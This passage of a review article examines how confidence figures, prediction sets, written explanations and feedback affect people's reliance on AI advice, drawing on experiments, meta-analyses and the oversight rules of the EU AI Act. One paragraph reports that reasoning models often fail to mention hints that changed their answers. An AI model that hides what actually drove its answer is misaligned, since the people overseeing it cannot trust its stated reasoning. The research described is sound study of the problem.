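Model A is calibrated, but model B is overconfident by 15 points in the first row and 5 in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases, so it is zero for model A and 10 points for model B.

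A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence figure useful. A third model could show 75% confidence on every scan and be right on 150 of the 200. Its calibration would be perfect, but the doctor couldn't use the figure to decide which answers to doubt. Model B's figures are too high, but they separate its better answers from its worse ones, so a doctor who learned to discount them could still benefit.

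People also have to read a confidence figure the way its designers meant it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) showed people an AI's verdict that a claim about windmills was false, "with 31% certainty". Someone who reads this as a probability would conclude that the claim is probably true. But the researchers calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If certainty is 100% minus the entropy in bits, then 31% corresponds to a probability of about 81% that the claim is false. If designers show a percentage, it should therefore be the estimated chance that the answer is right.

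### Percentages, hedges and prediction sets

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications. When the AI's confidence was shown as a high percentage, people relied on the AI more and reported less mental effort.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined part of what appears to be the same loan data with data from a study of job applications, for a total of 242 people. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people also decided correctly. The published coefficients imply that the chance of a correct decision rose from 49% to 73% for people who saw a general explanation of the model, and from 59% to 81% for those who saw an explanation of the particular prediction.

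These gains cover only the cases where the AI was right. In the loan task, the researchers balanced the cases so that confident predictions were wrong as often as unconfident ones. The confidence figure was therefore no guide to which predictions to follow, and people who trusted it would have lost as much on the wrong predictions as they gained on the right ones.

Even an informative confidence score may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people followed an AI's income predictions more often when its confidence was high, but found no evidence that this made their decisions more accurate. A likely reason is that people and models often find the same cases difficult. For example, telling a doctor that the model is unsure about a scan doesn't help her if she can't read the scan either.

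Language models can also express doubt in words. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Hedges are less precise than percentages, because one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 20% can't tell whether "possibly" meets that threshold.

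A prediction set lists every answer the model can't rule out. Developers can build one with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Take past cases with known answers that the model did not learn from.
2. Record the probability the model gave to the right answer in each case.
3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

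Suppose the cut-off is 8%, and the model assigns probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5% to four possible conditions. The doctor sees the first three. If one condition has a probability of 95% on another scan, she sees only that one. About 90% of the sets will contain the right answer if new cases resemble the past ones, but that is an average over all scans, and the sets may omit the right answer more often on difficult scans. For a yes-or-no decision, she learns only that the model is uncertain if the set contains both answers.

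In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal prediction sets with simpler lists of the model's top answers. On easy images, the prediction sets were no better and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small.

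*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a simpler display that always showed the model's top two answers, with no such guarantee. On a subset of low-confidence items, the display raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not significant. The researchers interpret this difference as over-reliance, because people adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. But even when the AI was wrong, people were not detectably less accurate with the display than without it.

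Without any of these displays, people judge a language model's reliability from its text, and they tend to overestimate it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

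### Why written reasons persuade

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that the answer is right. For the experiments in *Adjust for Trust*, the researchers had GPT-4o write three or four sentences supporting each option in every question, including the wrong options.

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and the doctor finds its reasons convincing for 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. When she reads a convincing reason, the chance that the answer is right is

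(0.75 × 0.80) / (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 77%

The AI's written reason should hardly change the reader's mind. But people who write fluently and in detail about a subject often know it well, so readers have some cause to treat fluent writing as a sign of knowledge. Checking what the text says usually takes the same expertise as answering the question, and the reader may be using the AI because she lacks that expertise.

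Researchers worried about this effect before people used language models widely. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. But Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the law-school questions from that paper, showed that following the AI too often explained very little of people's loss in performance.

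*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested reasons written by a much newer model, GPT-5.1. 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. The AI had assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details and from both together. Everybody saw the overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, and half the participants saw written reasons.

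| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with reasons | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with reasons | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

These are the gains of 2.1 and 3.8 points described earlier, and there was no sign that reasons helped people tell right advice from wrong. Averaged over both formats, people followed right advice 4.7 points more often and overrode wrong advice 2.3 points less often, though the second change could be chance. The net gain was 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. People in every group would have done better by following the AI every time.

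The evidence for even this gain is weak. The gain was significant in the planned one-sided test, but the two-sided 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.33. Participants also had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car, so the experiment does not show how people would use the reasons if they could answer immediately.

Showing the separate verdicts had a clearer effect, which was partly harmful. When the photograph and the technical details led the AI to the same verdict, showing both verdicts made people follow right advice more often (80.0% against 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). When the verdicts differed, showing them had almost no effect. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not, so people could not use agreement to judge which advice to follow. People may have treated the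 verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

### Reasons compared with evidence

A written reason is more useful if people can check it. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty figure and two documents they could open. People could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group read reasons for the verdict. Another read reasons for the AI's certainty, for example that a document contradicted the claim. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty.

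| | Reasons for certainty | Reasons for verdict | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Difference | 39.3 points | 36.6 points | 37.3 points |
| Documents: opened all of them | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated usefulness of explanation, from 1 to 7 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |

Neither kind of reason had a detectable effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, or on how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. People with reasons opened fewer documents, so the reasons apparently saved them some reading. That could be a benefit if their decisions were equally good, but Warren and colleagues did not test for equivalence. Some people found the reasons for certainty confusing because these reasons listed points for and against the same verdict.

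People said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence helps people assess AI advice critically. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group could open them. Measuring that would require a group without documents.

Evidence may also replace the AI's advice instead of helping people judge it, since a fact-checker who has time to read every document may not need the AI's verdict. In a pilot study, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked whether people would use the AI's verdict instead, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

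How easily people can reach the evidence matters too. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review, people clicked on links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In this study, the documents opened inside the same window, and only three people never opened one. The researchers chose the documents and told people to consider them reasonably reliable, without naming the sources. Some people treated statistics as a sign of quality, so they might have trusted a poor source too much if an AI system had retrieved one full of numbers.

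People who trusted the AI less reported using the documents more (a correlation of −0.29). Trust correlated positively with following the AI in the whole sample (0.43), but negatively in each of the three groups. Since trust did not detectably differ between the groups, one set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined cases in which the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may mention such hints more often. The model's argument about the scan can still help the doctor if she can check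 it against the image. But she shouldn't use it to predict where the model will fail unless studies have shown that such reasons help people do that.

### Answering first, waiting and asking for help

If people accept advice too readily, designers can change when it appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

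Later evidence on having people answer before they see the AI's advice is mixed. In an experiment by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. Spillner and colleagues found the opposite when they randomly assigned people in their student drop-out study to see the advice immediately (152 people) or after a first answer (146 people). Those who answered first were significantly more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. Their odds of agreeing were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 61%.

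Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Some people may also have made the same mistake as the AI in their first answer, then felt reassured when it agreed with them. The study counted these cases as over-reliance too. Everyone saw the same four AI errors, so the result may also depend on those errors. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a first answer protects people from bad advice.

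People who answered first also took longer, spending an average of 16.4 minutes on the study, compared with 13.8 minutes for those who saw the advice immediately. If all the extra time went into the 15 decisions, it added about ten seconds to each, which would be about seven minutes for a doctor with forty scans. That time would be worth spending to catch a missed cancer, but this experiment found no such benefit.

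The order also changed how explanations affected trust. People who answered first reported more trust with explanations than without them (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5), while people who saw the advice immediately reported less (3.09 against 3.25). A company that asks for a first answer when testing explanations, but not in the released product, may therefore find that users react differently. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer during testing, to learn how people and the AI differ, and showing the advice immediately in the final product. If first answers are worth collecting at work, the organisation could instead combine independent judgments, which Berger and colleagues found more accurate than giving people advice.

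Giving explanations only on request takes less time, because people who don't want one can skip it. But in an earlier experiment that Cau and Spano describe having run, explanations on request did not significantly reduce over-reliance, whichever type people could ask for. People who most need an explanation may feel too sure to ask for one.

The evidence is too inconsistent for a hospital to choose displays by personality. Some researchers expect these designs to work better for people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. In their combined analysis, Cau and Spano report that explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high need. That result comes from only 133 decisions (p = 0.041), and the published percentages are hard to reconcile with the coefficients. Their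 study with 288 people found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between the two groups.

### Adapting help to the user's trust

An intervention that is useful at one moment can be unnecessary at another. *Adjust for Trust* first measured how reliance varied with trust, which people rated from 0 to 10 after every decision. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

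The researchers then tried to counteract both tendencies. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. They tested each intervention with doctors making diagnoses and with laypeople answering science questions. The laypeople used either a calibrated AI or an overconfident one, which was right only about 80% of the time when it stated 95%. Compared with people who got no reasons, the changes at those moments were:

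| Reasons shown | Main error | All inappropriate reliance | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer, at low trust | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Fell by 9–38% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Against the answer, at high trust | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Fell by 19–36% | Rose by 8–20% |

The 38% reduction is the largest across the three settings, and it applies only when trust was low and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Across all disagreements, the benefits were smaller. The figure refers to the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, not to the number of mistakes.

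Showing reasons all the time worked less well, and constant supporting reasons made doctors' decisions less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who keep seeing misleading reasons stop trusting them, and that people pay less attention to counterarguments they see every time. People did better overall when the AI gave supporting reasons when their trust was low and counterarguments when it was high, in the same session, than when it used only one of the two. The researchers report that the findings also held when a real language model gave the advice.

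The comparison has two weaknesses. People who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait. The researchers also assigned people to conditions at random but compared moments of low or high trust, which were not assigned at random. If good reasons restore some people's trust, those whose trust stays low are a different group from the low-trust people who never saw any reasons. With 20 doctors or 30 laypeople per condition, such differences could matter.

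Pauses took less time and effort, and they also helped when trust was high. In that case, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions. The researchers tested this only on science questions with the calibrated AI. Pausing on ten of the doctor's forty scans would add less than two minutes to her work. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The message was also untrue because the AI was doing no extra work, and users who found out would have good reason to trust it less.

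The main obstacle to adapting help this way is measuring how much a person trusts the AI at any moment. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, but could not reliably identify when it was low or high. A hospital would therefore have to ask the doctor to rate her trust after every scan. She might resent that more than the pause, and if she typed the same number each time to finish quickly, the system would have no changes in trust to adapt to.

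## Results across studies and in working practice

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. For example, heatmaps helped radiologists find lung lesions, but explanations had no detectable benefit for fraud analysts. Researchers use meta-analyses to estimate the average effect and how much effects vary between experiments. Few of the experiments in these meta-analyses took place at work, so studies of professionals provide a separate check.

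### Reading a pooled effect

Experimenters measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or quality ratings. To combine them, meta-analysts usually convert each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, where J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9)

N is the total number of people in the two groups, and J slightly reduces the estimate in small samples. If doctors with a heatmap are right on 80% of scans, doctors without one on 75%, and individual doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

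The same improvement can produce different values of g depending on how many cases each person judges. Suppose doctors' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. A 5-point gain then gives a g of about 0.61 if each doctor reads 500 scans, but only 0.37 if each reads 15, because luck spreads the scores more in a short test. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled studies in which the number of images per person varied about this much, and did not adjust for it.

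Results also differ for reasons other than chance, which is called heterogeneity. The statistic I² estimates the share of the variation that chance cannot explain. It was 93.8% when Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using AI with people alone, and 97.7% when they compared people using AI with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

Unlike I², a prediction interval shows how far apart the results are, because it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) estimated that explanations added 0.07 standard deviations to the benefit of AI advice, with a prediction interval from −0.59 to 0.74. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a new explanation could plausibly lower their accuracy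 by about 6 points or raise it by about 7.

The comparison group matters even more. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions. It compared people who received AI advice with explanations to people who received advice without explanations and to people who had no AI. The table also includes *AutoAnalysis*, an automated meta-analysis from October 2026 that covers only generative AI.

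| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Evidence | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against person alone | 370 effect sizes | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against the better of the two | 370 effect sizes | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against person alone | 1,955 effect sizes | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
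| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against the better of the two | 171 effect sizes | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Haag | Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 people | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Explained advice against unexplained advice | 7,706 people | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the 0.52 benefit of explained AI apparently comes from the advice, though a company selling an explanation tool could accurately quote the whole figure. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the 0.09 effect of explanations is less than one percentage point of accuracy. An experiment would need about 1,940 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, far more than most of the experiments in earlier sections had.

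### Why the meta-analyses differ on explanations

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in augmentation or synergy between experiments with and without explanations. In 2026, they found greater augmentation in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but they do not report a corresponding link with synergy.

The two analyses share almost no studies. The first covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note in the preprint that about 85% of its effect sizes come from choices between fixed options. The second covers 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, often on open-ended tasks. In those tasks, an explanation may be a paragraph that supplies facts or shows how to do the next step. It could help someone write a report or a program even if it taught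 them nothing about the model. This difference would explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested it.

Both results also come from comparing experiments with one another, not people whom researchers had randomly assigned to see explanations or not. Suppose explanations have no effect at all. Experiments with a strong AI show an average gain of 0.7 and those with a weak AI 0.3. If three quarters of the experiments with explanations happen to use a strong AI, but only a quarter of those without, the averages are:

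- With explanations: 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6
- Without explanations: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4

Explanations would seem to add 0.2. The example is realistic in one respect, because Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where the AI was stronger than the person. They tested each such characteristic (moderator) separately, so they could not hold the AI's strength constant while examining explanations. They also did not correct for the number of tests. They call these analyses exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

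The lack of a significant difference in 2024 does not prove that explanations are useless either. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. They still suggest that researchers study explanations less and the division of labour more, which a non-significant moderator does not justify.

Haag's comparison is better evidence on this question because its control groups saw the advice without explanations. The benefit of explanations was small and shrank as the risk of bias fell, from 0.28 in high-risk studies to 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was no longer significant. Haag's ratings were also fairly lenient, since a study could count as low-risk without a published plan. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

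Feature attributions added 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), but the interval for similar examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so one type may still be better than another. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type. For example, a counterfactual might help an applicant plan but slow down a loan officer who only has to approve or reject the loan. Haag left out experiments in which people predicted the model's output, so the analysis did not test whether explanations improve understanding.

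The automated analysis also has weaknesses. AI agents screened 15,495 records and extracted the data. A second agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of a sample of screening decisions and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. With only 30 papers checked, up to about 10% of papers could still contain errors, and the two agents may make the same mistakes. Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished and that the estimated gain of 0.53 is too high. The comparison with the better of person and AI uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because few researchers had measured how the AI performed alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained significant.

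### When the AI is much better than the person

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Even so, people improved most over their unaided performance when the AI was better.

Both patterns can occur without any change in how people treat advice. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of scans, makes her errors independently of the AI, follows 70% of right advice that contradicts her and follows 50% of wrong advice. As the AI improves, the results are:

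| AI alone | Doctor with AI | Gain over doctor alone | Difference from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.0% | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 80% | 81.5% | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| 95% | 89.8% | 14.8 | −5.2 |

When the best AI is wrong and the doctor's own answer was right, she still corrects it half the time, but such cases are rare. She loses far more by rejecting correct advice. To match the AI without getting better at catching its errors, she would have to follow 92% of the correct advice that contradicts her.

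People may also behave differently with a better AI. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People could therefore pay much less attention to an explanation once the mediocre model it was tested with is upgraded.

Such gaps between people and AI now occur in professional work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' scores.

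Some earlier optimism depended on people knowing things that the AI did not. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer if they know and otherwise accept what the model says. That strategy works only as long as people know some answers that the model gets wrong, which becomes rarer as models improve.

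Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which participants knew the model was usually but not always right. One study had 192 participants, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They did better than the rest when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the other study, people searched online to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

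Experiments with weaker AI remain useful for some questions. People can struggle to read a crowded chart, or stick to their first answer, however accurate the model is. Newer studies of generative AI also found augmentation without synergy. But an old experiment in which a person and AI together did better than either alone is poor evidence for keeping a person involved today, because the person may have been more accurate than the AI used then. Researchers should score the current model alone on the same cases before relying on such a result. They should be equally cautious about old rates of over-reliance, because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

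### Counting the same evidence twice

One possible explanation for the shortfall is correlation neglect, the tendency to treat two sources as independent when they share evidence. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of their own readings.

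Suppose half of the patients in a group have a disease, and a treatment is worth its risks only if the probability of disease exceeds 80%. A doctor sees a finding that multiplies the odds by 3, which takes the probability from 50% to 75%. The table compares a weak AI that has detected only this finding with a stronger one that has also detected a faint pattern that doubles the odds:

| | AI's estimate | Correct combined estimate | If she treats the AI as independent |
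|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Stronger AI | 86% | 86% | 95% |

With the weak AI, she treats a patient she should not treat, although the AI's output contained nothing false. She is still too confident with the stronger AI, but in that case treatment is the right choice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works this out mathematically. The harm depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

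- With little overlap, even a weak AI's advice helps.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and a better one supplies enough new information to outweigh the double counting.
- With high overlap, advice is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

In the model, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes best at every level of overlap if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and the model leaves out reasons for human involvement such as legal responsibility.

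Correlation neglect (double counting the information that the doctor and the AI share) and underweighting the AI's advice have opposite effects when the two agree. Correlation neglect makes the doctor too confident, while underweighting keeps her too close to her own estimate. A hospital that corrected only the underweighting, by urging doctors to trust the AI, could make the double counting worse.

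A heatmap might reduce double counting by showing the doctor that the AI has marked the finding she already noticed. It could also increase double counting if she takes the red patch as confirmation, much as people in the used-car experiment may have treated two verdicts from one model as two opinions. Researchers could test for these effects by comparing cases where the AI and the doctor rely on the same evidence with cases where they rely on different evidence.

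### Learning when to follow the AI

People may also do poorly because experiments give them no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

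| Conditions | Effect sizes | g against the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues found that in studies with explanations, the data were about 21 times as probable if feedback made a difference as if it did not. They found no evidence that feedback mattered in studies without explanations. They conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

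The idea is plausible. A heatmap that highlights the edge of a scan means little to a doctor who has never learned the outcomes of such cases. After seeing the outcomes of 50 cases, she may learn that the model is usually wrong when it highlights the edge. She can then use the heatmap to tell good advice from bad.

The evidence is thin, however. No study in the set randomly varied feedback, and the 24 effect sizes come from at most ten papers. Researchers may give feedback more often in tasks where the answer is clear and the pattern easy to learn, and such tasks could favour synergy for other reasons. Berger and colleagues added each of the other moderators to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect never changed. This makes those moderators a less likely explanation, but differences that nobody recorded could still account for the effect.

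In three studies with data on every decision, participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. A stronger test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and compare their later decisions.

### Professionals and real work

Studies of professionals support several laboratory findings, most clearly the danger of wrong advice. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were better at resisting the wrong suggestions, but were still far less accurate than usual.

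Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, for example one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time, and the predictions changed this as follows:

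| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than with no AI. The small benefit with the standard model is similar to Haag's pooled estimate. Hospitals should not count on a heatmap to reveal a model's bias to a doctor making a diagnosis.

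Augmentation, where people decide better with AI than without it, is the most consistent laboratory result, but it is less dependable among experts. The physicians gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, and Agarwal's radiologists gained almost nothing from AI on average. In Yu and colleagues' radiology study, AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened that of others, and it was hard to predict who would benefit. All three studies used prepared cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

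Field studies of everyday work show a similar difference between novices and experts. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which generative AI raised the productivity of new customer-support agents by about 30%. In experiments with 4,867 software developers, published the same year, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and junior developers gained the most. But in a 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, so the slowdown may not recur, but the mistaken belief is another reason to measure performance instead of asking people about it.

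These workplace studies measured output, not whether people could tell good advice from bad, and none isolated the effect of explanations. Margondai and colleagues chose their examples to support an argument about human roles, so the pattern across them is suggestive but is not a pooled estimate.

Long-term use may also change what people can do alone. In an observational study published in 2025, 19 endoscopists found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. This could be the loss of skill that Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect. However, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. An earlier randomised trial of the same kind of AI had found no improvement in detection.

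### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article does not prescribe any particular type of explanation, such as a heatmap.

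Article 86 applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as rejecting a loan application. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring. For AI in products under EU safety law, which may include a model that reads scans, it moved them to 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, so organisations will need to check its date separately.

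There is reason to doubt that a legal requirement alone will make human oversight work. In 2022, Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask, so oversight can lend legitimacy to a flawed system. Margondai and colleagues recommend that regulators set measurable standards for the person and the system together, such as how often people detect errors.

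A user study could supply those measurements. A hospital could mix scans with known AI errors into a realistic series and record how often doctors override the errors and how often they override correct advice. If they caught 40 of 50 errors, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%, or wider if only a few doctors had read the scans. To measure automation bias, the hospital would compare the doctors' error rate on the scans with AI errors with that of doctors who read the same scans without AI. The AI errors should be as rare as they are in practice, so that doctors check no more carefully than they do at work.

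Such a study could show that oversight fails under the tested conditions. It could not prove compliance, because the Act sets no minimum detection rate and a court would also consider matters such as training and authority to intervene.

For Article 86, the participants should be people like the rejected applicant, not loan officers. After reading the explanation, they would say what part the AI played in the decision and which facts counted most. Some of the test decisions should rest on a factual error, such as treating a repaid debt as unpaid, so researchers can see whether participants notice the error and know what to dispute.
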